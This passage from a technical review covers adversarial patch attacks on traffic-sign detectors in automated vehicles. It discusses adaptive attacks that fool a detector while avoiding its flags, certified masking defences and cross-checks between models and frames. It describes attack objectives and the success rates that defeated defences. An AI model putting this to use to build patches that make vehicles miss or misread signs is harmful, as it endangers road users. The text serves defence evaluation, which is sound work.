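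Those attacks made faint changes across a whole small image, whereas a patch on a traffic sign is conspicuous but confined to one area, so the parallel is not exact. The result still shows that a defence can have a catch rate near 100% and provide almost no protection.

### Two aims in one search

The static attacks described earlier look for a patch that lowers the stop-sign confidence on average over many viewing conditions A. An adaptive attack adds a term for the flag and minimises

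mean over A of [ L_read(X_adv) + λ · L_flag(X_adv) ]

L_read is low when the detector misses or misreads the sign, L_flag is low when the defence raises no flag, and λ sets how much L_flag counts relative to L_read. With λ = 0 the attack is static, meaning that it ignores the defence, as in the test that the Ad-YOLO paper calls white-box.

The choice of λ can determine the outcome of a test. In this invented example, L_read is the stop-sign confidence, L_flag is the flag score, and both have a threshold of 0.25.

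| Patch | Stop-sign confidence | Flag score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | Sign missed, patch flagged |
| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | Sign missed, no flag |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | Sign detected, no flag |

Only patch B achieves both aims. A search selects A when λ = 0.1, B when λ = 1 and C when λ = 10. A tester who tried only 0.1 and 10 would wrongly conclude that the defence works.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the problem with patch C "perturbation waste", because the search keeps lowering a flag score that is already low enough, at the expense of fooling the model. Their attack avoids this by working only on whichever aim it has not yet met. It broke four detection methods that had withstood earlier attacks, reducing the protected classifiers' accuracy to 0% while the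 flags did worse than random guessing. Against one method, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for attacks, it reached 100% with the same limit on the size of the change.

An attacker's two aims, fooling the detector and avoiding the flag, conflict when the flag is triggered by whatever makes the patch harmful. Zmask, for example, checks for unusually strong activations inside the detector, and a patch may need those activations to override the sign.

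Fooling the detector and evading the defence hardly conflict when the defence flags a feature the attack doesn't need. The MITRE patch detector seemed to react to strong colour and texture, which an attacker may be able to tone down without weakening the attack much. In some designs, achieving one aim also achieves the other. For example, an attack that hides the sign from the detector also removes the box that an anomaly score would have checked.

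A separate patch class should be hard to evade if the detector has learned what makes patches harmful, but a different style of patch may get past it if the detector has learned only what the training patches looked like.

### Defences broken between 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detection methods they studied, which came from seven papers. The least effective methods used a second neural network, or extra layers, to recognise attacks. The most resistant one switched off random parts of the classifier, ran it repeatedly and flagged images on which the predictions varied. Their first adaptive attack on this method failed, and the method looked fairly secure because it still flagged 60% of the altered images. They then changed the attack's objective to an average over many random versions of the network, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On small colour photographs,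 the new attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them.

Keeping the defence's details secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the randomised method on separate data and attacked that copy, and 90% of the resulting digit images fooled the original.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why many evaluations had gone wrong. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the images that fool the network. The attack then stalls, and the evaluator mistakes a failed search for a secure defence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three causes:

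- a step in the defence has no usable gradient, for example because it rounds values or makes a hard yes-or-no decision;
- the defence is random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next;
- the defence passes its output through the network many times, which makes the gradient vanish or grow out of control.

Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each of them. They defeated seven of the nine relevant defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

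Almost no papers proposing a defence tested it against an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though most of the original papers had included an adaptive test.

The defenders' tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Other tests used attacks that optimised a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

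In one of their approaches, the attacker makes the network's internal features for the altered image resemble those of a clean image from another class, rather than directly lowering the score used to flag it. A distance-based anomaly score like Lee, Park and Kang's would then measure those features as close to a familiar class. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks defeat new defences.

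### Is flagging easier than reading?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, for many kinds of attack, noticing that someone has tampered with a sign is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to reading the sign correctly despite the tampering.

The theorem is about a classifier that can either give a class or raise a flag. It is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it reads x correctly without a flag and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either reads it correctly or flags it. Distance can be any metric, such as the Euclidean distance between pixel values. From such a classifier, one can build another that never raises a flag and correctly reads every altered image within distance ε/2. Given an altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

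1. Run the flagging classifier on x̂. If it raises no flag, use its class.
2. If it raises a flag, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not flag, and use the class it gives that image.

In step 1 the class must be right, because x̂ lies within ε of x and the classifier did not flag it. The search in step 2 always finds something, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and raises no flag. It may find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality gives

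d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The flagging classifier is robust up to ε and did not flag x′, so its class for x′ must also be right.

Searching all those images would take far too long to be practical. But the new classifier needs no additional training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible. The reported figures for one detection method implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 detection methods, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the methods had been tested only against static attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

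The theorem does not carry over directly to patches, as Tramèr points out, because people usually measure a patch by its area, and area does not obey the triangle inequality. If one small patch separates x from x̂ and another separates x̂ from x′, then x and x′ may differ in two distant places that no single small patch could cover.

Counting patches instead of measuring their area solves this. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of s × s squares that together cover every pixel where they differ. This is a metric because the squares for two successive changes also cover the combined change. By the theorem with ε = 2, if a classifier withstands any two patches of this size, by flagging them or reading the sign anyway, there is also a classifier that reads the sign correctly despite any single patch. The theorem doesn't apply to a defence designed for only one patch,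 so flagging a single patch may be easier than reading the sign despite it. Zheng et al. tested defences with two and three patches, but only with a static attack.

Two speed limit signs may differ only in their first digit, so if a well-made sticker turns the 3 in "30" into an 8, the camera image may be indistinguishable from that of a genuine "80" sign. A defence that uses only the image then has to either accept the altered sign or flag genuine ones. Small stickers cannot make a stop sign look like another standard sign, because none is similar enough.

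### Adaptive tests on patch finders

Most of these results concern faint changes to a whole image. The benchmark by Zheng et al. tested patches, but on person detection. In its adaptive tests, SAC was easy to bypass, and so was LGS once the attack was also optimised for smoothness. Of the four defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected, while SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO's patch class weakened. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, and Zmask and Jedi were also relatively resistant.

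Zheng et al. give two reasons for this resistance. They argue that Zmask and Jedi detect properties that patches need, strong activations and high entropy, so a patch without them may avoid detection but also does less harm. PAD and DIFFender are hard to optimise against because PAD relies on SAM, a large model that divides images into objects, and DIFFender's image generator works partly at random.

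The conflict between the attacker's aims in the argument about Zmask and Jedi is real, so better search methods should not remove it entirely. But both defences were among the three weakest in the benchmark's static tests, and an attacker who already has a patch that works against Zmask has little need for an adaptive one.

*AdROD* tested some of the same patch finders on photographs of stop signs, using an ordinary patch and a deliberately smooth one. The table gives attack success rates against YOLO.

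| Patch | No defence | SAC | LGS | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 72.8% | 52.1% | 65.5% |
| Smooth | 37.5% | 37.5% | 41.4% | 48.3% |

Making the patch smooth roughly halved its strength against undefended YOLO, which supports the idea that the aims conflict. The smooth patch succeeded slightly more often with LGS or Jedi than without them, but an attacker would still do better with the ordinary patch against either defence. SAC made no difference to either patch. The smooth design was only one attempt, and a search run against the complete defence might find a better compromise.

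### Will resistance based on difficult searches last?

The explanations for why PAD and DIFFender resist attack match two causes of useless gradients in the textbook's list. PAD's complexity may leave the attacker without a usable gradient, and DIFFender adds randomness. Both may therefore have resisted attack only because of which attacks have been tried so far. Attackers can replace a difficult step with a simpler approximation, average over random runs, or use a search that needs only the scores. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences with all three techniques.

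PAD's slowness may also have protected it. At about 30 seconds per image, a 1,000-step search takes more than eight hours even if each step uses only one image, so testers may run out of time before the search finds its strongest attack. A version fast enough for use in a vehicle would also be quicker to attack.

Randomness may be a more lasting defence. If the defence draws new random numbers for each frame, the attacker cannot know them in advance and needs a patch that works for most of them. Carlini and Wagner considered the randomised method the most promising of the ten they tested because it forced attackers to make much larger changes to the image. Randomness makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, and the added difficulty could matter for a patch that must also fit on a sign and work from many angles.

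Defences have also been protected by the need for a specialist to design a new attack for each one. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could break published defences for image classifiers. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as clean exercises, but only 9 of 51 defences in their original research code. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the second figure probably understates what they can do now. A defence that is safe only because an expert needs several weeks to attack it is a poor choice for a car that will stay on the road for fifteen years.

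Designers can also retrain the detector on each new attack. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, did this for up to five rounds with YOLOv10 and images of people. In each round they made patches against the latest model, then trained the next model on those patches.

In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, the patches lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Patches made against retrained models were on average more harmful than those made against the original model. With three patches per round, the models resisted better but partly lost their resistance to patches from earlier rounds. Keeping all the old patches in the training set prevented this. Bayer and colleagues still concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough. Their models did not flag patches, but detectors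 with a patch class go through the same cycle, since their designers also have to supply new examples.

### Adaptive tests on traffic signs

Few researchers have run adaptive attacks on defended traffic-sign detectors, and no one seems to have published a test of an attack that tries both to hide a sign from a YOLO detector and to suppress the detector's patch or damage flag. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave attacks that use direct access to the network for future work. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes a joint attack on several models, but its road test used a printed stop sign designed to fool only the object detector. IYOLO-TS was tested against an attack on the finished model, but its developers did not say whether the attack had to avoid the "attacked" classes.

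The most complete test is in *AdROD*, which is designed to recover hidden signs rather than flag them. It generates ten random variants of YOLO for each frame and keeps some low-confidence boxes if the variants' objectness scores differ widely. The attacker knows the method but not the random numbers, and prepares the patch using the undefended detector and either two or ten sample variants.

A patch designed only against undefended YOLO succeeded in 72.8% of attacks on that model and 19.5% of attacks on AdROD. The table shows the results for attackers with more knowledge.

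| Attacker also has | Sample variants | Success against undefended YOLO | Success against AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old variants | 2 | 62.5% | 24.1% |
| The generator | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| Both | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| Old variants | 10 | 32.6% | 18.4% |
| The generator | 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| Both | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

The best adaptive patch raised the success rate against AdROD by only about six percentage points. This is encouraging, but there are signs that the search did not find the best patches. Ten variants should represent the defence better than two, yet they produced weaker patches, which failed most of the time even against undefended YOLO. With two variants, an attacker with both the old variants and the generator also did slightly worse than one with only the generator, although with ten variants the attacker with both did better.

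Another attack tried to hide the sign and also reduce the disagreement between variants. It was tested with seven values of the weight λ, including zero, and every non-zero weight made it less successful against AdROD. *AdROD* attributes this to a conflict between the two aims. But a patch that pushed objectness close to zero in every variant would achieve both, since the variants would then agree that there was no sign. The conflict may arise during the search, because leaving the sign visible to every variant is an easier way to make them agree. Bryniarski and colleagues' method was designed for this kind of problem, so it would be useful to test it on AdROD next.

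### What a convincing test needs

The test should give the attacker the detector, the defence, its thresholds and its training method, and withhold only random numbers drawn while the vehicle is driving. The attacker should search for attacks on the whole system, and an attack should count as successful only if it produces a wrong result without a flag. If an attack makes the detector miss the sign on 60% of approaches and the defence flags half of those, the attack has succeeded on 30% of approaches. Attacks that hide a sign, cause it to be misread or make a false one appear need separate tests, because a defence that flags one type may miss another.

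A failed attack is only good evidence if the search was working properly. Testers can check this in several ways:

1. Try several weights λ and more than one search method, including one that does not use gradients.
2. Include the best static patches among the adaptive attacker's options. The adaptive success rate can then never be lower than the static one.
3. Give the attacker more time, more knowledge or a larger patch. If success falls, the search is at fault.
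4. Let the patch cover the whole sign. If the attack still fails, something is probably wrong with the test, since the attacker could simply print a different sign.

The results should include the catch rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%, while Bryniarski and colleagues use 5%. For traffic signs even 1% is high, because so few signs carry a patch. Tramèr shows how to combine the figures into a lower limit on robust accuracy:

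robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (error rate on clean signs + false alarm rate + share of attacks missed)

With rates of 3%, 2% and 10%, the defence correctly reads the clean sign without flagging it, and either flags or correctly reads the attacked one, for at least 85% of signs. This figure is of little use unless the share of attacks missed was measured with the strongest attack found.

Tests of printed patches on real signs should follow the digital tests, with results for each vehicle approach to a sign as well as for each frame. A defence that flags a patch in 20% of frames would have a 99% chance of flagging it at least once in 20 frames if the frames were independent. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real figure could be much lower. False alarms also accumulate, and a rate of 1% per frame would give an 18% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent frames.

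Finally, people who did not design the defence should try to break it, and they need its code and trained model to do so. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods they tested because the original code was unavailable. Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they tested.

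## Defences with a proof against small patches

Even a thorough adaptive test can miss a stronger attack. A certified defence rules out that possibility for a limited class of attacks. Its designers prove that, for a given photograph of a sign, no patch of a stated size can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever is printed on it. The proof holds even if the attacker has a copy of the defence.

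The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. A certified accuracy of 60% means the defence correctly identifies at least 60% of the test signs against the worst possible patch. The actual share may be higher, because the defence may also withstand attacks on images for which the proof fails.

The proof holds for patches of any appearance, including an optimised pattern, a naturalistic patch, a plain black sticker and a small graffiti tag, so the designer doesn't have to guess what attackers will use.

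### How double masking works

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence blanks out many different areas of the image in turn, without trying to find the patch. It chooses these areas so that at least one will completely cover any possible patch.

If the patch is p pixels wide and the mask moves s pixels at a time, the mask must be at least

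m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image and steps of 5 pixels, this gives 9 × 9 masks. They start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. A patch that starts in any of columns 0 to 4 fits inside a mask over columns 0 to 8, one that starts in columns 5 to 9 fits inside the next mask, and so on. The same six positions vertically make 36 masks in all.

PatchCleanser then reads a sign as follows:

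1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, note the most common class. Take each mask that gave a different class, leave it in place, and classify the image again with each of the 36 masks added on top.
3. If all the predictions for one of these dissenting masks agree with its original class, return that class.
4. If no dissenting mask passes this check, return the most common class from step 1.

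Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit. Under 35 of the masks, enough of the patch remains visible to cause this error, but one mask covers the patch and the classifier outputs "stop". Adding a second mask doesn't change that output, so PatchCleanser returns "stop" even though the other 35 masks led to the wrong label.

### Why agreement under all pairs is enough

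To certify an image with PatchCleanser, the designer takes a clean photograph of a known sign and classifies it under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, plus 36 cases with a single mask, which makes 666 predictions. If all of them are correct, no patch that fits under a mask can make PatchCleanser return the wrong class for that image.

The proof relies on a mask m* that covers the whole patch. With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with m* in place, because nothing of the patch is left. The prediction under m* is therefore correct, and it stays correct when any second mask is added. PatchCleanser can return a class at three points, and each must give the right answer:

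- In step 1, all the predictions agree. One of them is the prediction under m*, so the agreed class is correct.
- In step 3, all the predictions for a dissenting mask agree. One of them has m* as the second mask, so that class is correct too.
- In step 4, suppose the most common class were wrong. Then m* would be a dissenting mask, and it would have passed the check in step 3. PatchCleanser can therefore reach step 4 only if the most common class is correct.

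The designer does not need to run an attack, because all 666 predictions are made on clean images. But the check requires the sign's true class, so a vehicle cannot certify a sign on the road. The vehicle can run the four steps, but it cannot tell whether the proof holds for that sign.

PatchCleanser's best certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1%, with patches covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the same network without the defence. Each image took 672 milliseconds on one graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. A faster version took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%.

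The faster version loses accuracy because it uses fewer masks, so each must be larger. In the 32 × 32 example, nine masks would reduce the 666 predictions to 45, but each mask would measure 14 × 14 pixels and hide 19% of the image instead of 8%. *CertMask* (2025) uses a different set of masks so that the computation needed for certification grows in proportion to the number of masks, but the defender must still know the patch size in advance.

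### German traffic signs

A mask that hides 8% of an image may cover the digits on a speed limit sign, whereas in a photograph of a dog it usually leaves much of the animal visible. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on cropped German signs of 43 classes in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. They used the 36 masks described above for a small network with 32 × 32 inputs, and 36 proportionally larger ones for a ResNet-50 with 128 × 128 inputs.

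With normal training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the images for the small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50. The small network misread about 3% of signs when a mask was at the image's border, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed-limit images was certified, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks with two masks from PatchCleanser's set covering parts of every training image, choosing central positions more often than random selection would. They left PatchCleanser itself unchanged, so the proof still applies. The table gives results for 2,000 test images.

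| Network and training | Clean signs, no defence | Clean signs, PatchCleanser | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

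The rise from 4.8% to 60.0% is large, and it holds against every patch within the limits. The last two columns are weaker evidence because the attack was static and not strong. The team optimised each patch against the undefended network, at a random position and for only 100 steps. All the patches were digital, and the team trained each network only once.

The defence also increases errors on clean signs, from 0.8% with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 6.3% with the best certified system. If one sign in 1,000 carries a patch, a vehicle using the certified system would make about 55 more errors on clean signs for every 1,000 signs it passes, and would avoid at most one error on a patched sign.

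Training cannot help if a sticker within the size limit turns a 30 sign into a perfect 80, or if a pair of masks hides everything that distinguishes two signs. Errors under central masks fell sharply after the new training, but the study doesn't report how many speed-limit images then received a certificate.

### Certifying a flag

PatchCleanser tries to read the sign despite the patch and gives no warning. A simpler rule, which provides a certified flag, classifies the image under each of the 36 masks and raises a flag if any two predictions differ. If all 36 predictions are correct on the clean sign, a patch cannot cause a wrong reading without a flag, because the prediction under the mask that covers the patch remains correct.

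This needs 36 correct predictions instead of 666, so more images should qualify. Minority Reports, an earlier defence based on the same idea, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images in Xiang and colleagues' tests. But at settings where its accuracy on clean images was similar to PatchCleanser's, both defences certified about 60%.

On traffic signs, false alarms would be the main problem. With normal training, the small network made so many more errors under central masks than under border masks that its predictions must have changed with the mask's position on more than half of the intact signs, and the rule would have flagged all of these. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified flags to some images whose masked versions receive different classes, which earlier methods could not certify.

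A designer could also run an ordinary classifier alongside PatchCleanser and raise a flag when they disagree. PatchCleanser is right on every certified sign, so any error by the ordinary classifier on those signs would raise a flag. With the two ResNet-50 networks in the table, this guarantee would hold for at least 60.0% of signs. Their error rates on clean signs, 0.8% and 6.3%, imply a false alarm rate between 5.5% and 7.1%. This is far better than flagging half of all signs, but still too high for a vehicle that brakes at every flag.

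### DetectorGuard: detect the object or raise an alert

All of these results assume that something has already found and cropped the sign. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) addresses hiding attacks on detectors. The system runs an ordinary detector such as YOLOv4 alongside a second network that estimates where objects of any kind are. If the second network finds a cluster of object-like areas that no YOLO box accounts for, the system raises an alert.

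The second network is harder to fool because each of its local scores depends on only 33 × 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only the scores near it. The system also replaces negative scores with zero, so an attacker can't push the affected scores below zero. To certify an object, the designer takes each possible patch position, sets the scores a patch there could affect to zero, and checks that enough high scores remain to form a cluster.

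The system will either detect at least part of a certified object or raise an alert. This guarantee doesn't cover the object's class, so a patch could still make the system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign without raising an alert. Xiang and Mittal suggest passing each detected sign to a robust classifier, which could be PatchCleanser.

On the KITTI driving dataset, DetectorGuard lowered YOLOv4's AP on clean images from 93.1% to 92.4%. Detection takes hardly any longer with DetectorGuard on two graphics processors, but about twice as long on one. DetectorGuard raised a false alert on 1.7% of clean images. At ten frames per second, that is about ten false alerts a minute, though they would tend to come in bursts.

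The guarantee covered few objects. The system certified 30.6% of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists against a patch far from the object, but only 2.1% against a patch on the object. Nearly 45% of the objects were smaller than the patch, so it could cover them completely. A small sticker on a sign is an easier case because it leaves part of the sign visible, but it is always on the object.

### ObjectSeeker: detect the object from part of the image

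Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, also defend against hiding attacks, but their system recovers the object instead of raising an alert. It needs no estimate of the patch's size or shape when it runs:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides it into two parts.
2. Blank out one part at a time and run the detector on what is left. This gives 120 masked images.
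3. Run the detector on the original image as well.
4. Discard a box from a masked image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap and have the same class, then add them to the boxes from the original image.

Any line that divides the image without crossing the patch leaves one part free of it. If the detector recognises the object from that part, the attacker cannot suppress the detection. The designer certifies an object by checking that this holds for every possible patch position, and that the box would remain after steps 4 and 5.

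The table gives the share of objects that DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker each certify against a patch covering 1% of the image, with both using the single-stage detector YOLOR. Only ObjectSeeker's figures include a guarantee of the right class.

| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, PASCAL-VOC | ObjectSeeker, PASCAL-VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
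| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

These figures count an object as detected if a box of the right class overlaps any part of it, which makes the guarantee weaker than it may sound. A box covering only a strip along the edge of a stop sign would count. PatchCleanser's certificate for a complete, centred sign would not apply to that strip, so simply chaining the two systems would not preserve both proofs.

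ObjectSeeker also doesn't prevent extra boxes. If a patch makes the detector report a speed limit where there is a stop sign, the system may recover the stop sign but also keep the speed limit, and the vehicle would have to choose between them. Such a conflict, or any box that appears only in masked images, could be used to flag a possible attack, but Xiang and colleagues did not design the system for this.

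Distant signs are difficult because the lines are too far apart. In a 416-pixel-wide image, the vertical lines are about 14 pixels apart. A 7-pixel sticker in the middle of a 20-pixel sign leaves less than 7 pixels on either side, so there may be no line between the sticker and the edge of the sign. On a 60-pixel sign with a 20-pixel sticker, there is always such a line, but the detector has to recognise the sign from a third of its width or less.

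ObjectSeeker reduced AP on clean images by about one point. Its larger drawback is computing time, since the detector has to process 121 images instead of one. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second on PASCAL-VOC. They suggest applying the defence to only some frames, which would leave the others unprotected.

Uncertified defences can still outperform certified ones when the attack isn't designed to evade the defence. In the person-detection benchmark, Zheng et al. tested a static attack on YOLOv3. AP for people was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, and 87.4% with NutNet, which is not. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's AP by an unknown amount, but ObjectSeeker's guarantee for certified objects would still hold against any single patch within the stated size.

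### What lies outside the proof

The limits in these proofs exclude most of the attacks on real signs described so far. The proof in the German study covers patches up to 16% of the width of the cropped image. On a 75-centimetre sign that fills the crop, this is a sticker about 12 centimetres wide. Etim and Szefer's most effective black sticker covered about eight times that area.

Designers can certify against larger patches by using larger masks, but the share of certified images falls. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against patches covering 8% of the image, and 20.5% against patches covering 25%. The share would probably be lower for signs, because a larger mask is more likely to hide the whole symbol. The proof doesn't apply to patches larger than the designer assumed. Blur and image compression can spread a sticker's effect beyond its edges, so the assumed size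 should include a margin.

Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defence allows for. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet images fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when it allowed for any rectangle covering 1% of the picture instead of only a square, which required masks of six shapes.

A proof that assumes one patch also fails for two stickers, unless a single mask can cover both. Eykholt and colleagues used a pair of rectangular stickers in their attack. PatchCleanser can use combinations of masks against two patches, but with 36 mask positions the number of predictions needed to certify an image rises from 666 to 66,711. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%.

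Masking cannot help against a full printed overlay or graffiti across the whole face, because no unaltered part of the sign is left to read. It also cannot help against light that covers the sign, such as the infrared disc in Kühr and colleagues' experiments. The proof could cover a small spot of light, but only if all the pixels it changes fit inside one mask.

The proof doesn't cover look-alike objects because there is no genuine sign underneath. If a detector reports a DiffSign poster as a stop sign, PatchCleanser may well return the same label under all 36 masks, since the rest of the poster still looks like a stop sign to the network. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard certify only that a real object won't disappear. Xiang and Mittal propose rechecking each box with a robust classifier that can also output "background", but they offer this as a practical measure without a proof.

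## Checking a sign against other models, earlier frames and maps

Nearly all the defences so far examine one camera image at a time. A vehicle usually has other evidence about a sign from earlier frames, a map and a second network that processes the same image. If one of these sources shows a stop sign and the detector does not, the system can flag the disagreement even though there is no box to examine. This is most useful against hiding attacks.

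### Comparing two networks on the same image

Many automated vehicles run an instance segmentation network alongside the object detector. It also finds and labels objects, but it marks the pixels that belong to each one. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of the chip maker Qualcomm compare the two outputs. An object counts as consistent if both networks give it the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example with an IoU of at least 50%. If M objects are consistent, and the networks report N_det and N_seg objects in total, then C_det = M / N_det and C_seg = M / N_seg. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two:

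C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg) = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

The score C is 1 if all the networks' outputs match and 0 if none do. The system flags the whole image when C falls below a threshold.

The Qualcomm team tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street scenes from BDD100K, attacking one network in each pair by adding faint noise to the whole image. AUROC was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best ones. One of the best pairs flagged 99.9% of the attacked images and ran at 20 frames per second, but the paper does not give the false alarm rate at that threshold. The networks were versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. RetinaNet is a single-stage detector, but the team did not test any YOLO models.

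These rates probably overstate how well the score would work against a sticker. The noise ruined the output for the entire scene, cutting one detector's mAP from 30.2% to 0.18%, whereas a sticker affects one sign. Suppose a scene has ten objects, both networks normally find all of them, and a sticker hides the stop sign from the detector alone. Then M = 9, N_det = 9 and N_seg = 10, so C = 18/19, or about 0.95. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one of the pairs in the study, so this scene would score higher than the average clean image. Flagging each unmatched sign separately would avoid the problem, but it could produce more false alarms, and the paper does not test it.

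Signs may also need a different choice of networks. The best pairs had similar architectures, because noise made for one network also disrupted the other but produced different false objects. If an attack hides a sign, similar networks might both miss it and therefore agree. Dissimilar networks should be safer. For example, Kühr and colleagues' infrared disc fooled YOLO11 at a distance but never fooled Faster R-CNN, so comparing the two would have revealed the attack.

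### The road test and attacks on both networks

For a road test, the Qualcomm team printed a stop sign with a pattern optimised to fool the object detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation network still found the sign. The system recorded an alert but did not pass it on to the software that controls the vehicle. The paper does not give the number of runs or a false alarm rate for the drive, so the test shows only that the two networks can disagree about a real printed sign.

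The attacker had also ignored the segmentation network. In further digital tests, the team attacked both networks together, first by simply adding their error scores and then with an adaptive attack that also rewarded agreement. The adaptive attack used the objective

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

where L_det and L_seg measure the two networks' errors, L_con measures how similar their candidate boxes are before NMS, and β sets the balance. The table gives the results for one pair.

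| Attack | Detector's mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Both, rewarding agreement | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the score from 0.10 to 0.52, still well below the clean average. AUROC fell as β increased but was 95% even at β = 0.995. The team concluded that the defence works against adaptive attacks, but said that a better formula for L_con might weaken it.

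A larger gap is that these attacks were designed to cause as many errors as possible. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign only needs both networks to miss that sign. If they both miss it and find everything else, they agree completely and C is 1. Fooling both networks this way with one printed pattern, from many distances, should be harder than fooling one, but the study does not measure how much harder.

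Look-alike signs are also difficult for this method. The DiffSign stop-sign poster fooled several detectors, so two of them would often both have detected a sign that was not there.

### Remembering a sign between frames

A vehicle normally acts on several frames, using a tracker to link detections of the same object over time. The tracker creates a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6, so it keeps tracking a sign that the detector misses for five frames in a row.

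Commercial sign-recognition systems often remember a recognised sign until the car has passed it, even if the camera no longer detects it. This design, called spatial memorisation, is a likely reason why attacks from academic papers have done much worse than expected on commercial systems overall, although some worked every time against particular functions.

With spatial memorisation, a hiding attack has to work in every frame before the car reaches the sign, because a single detection defeats the attack. An appearing attack only has to work once, because the false sign then stays in memory. This may help explain why the DiffSign posters worked so well on production cars.

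To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a camera records 20 frames as the car approaches a sign. One attack hides a real sign in 90% of frames, another makes a false sign appear in 10%, and the result in each frame is independent of the others.

| Rule for remembering a sign | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | 12% | 88% |
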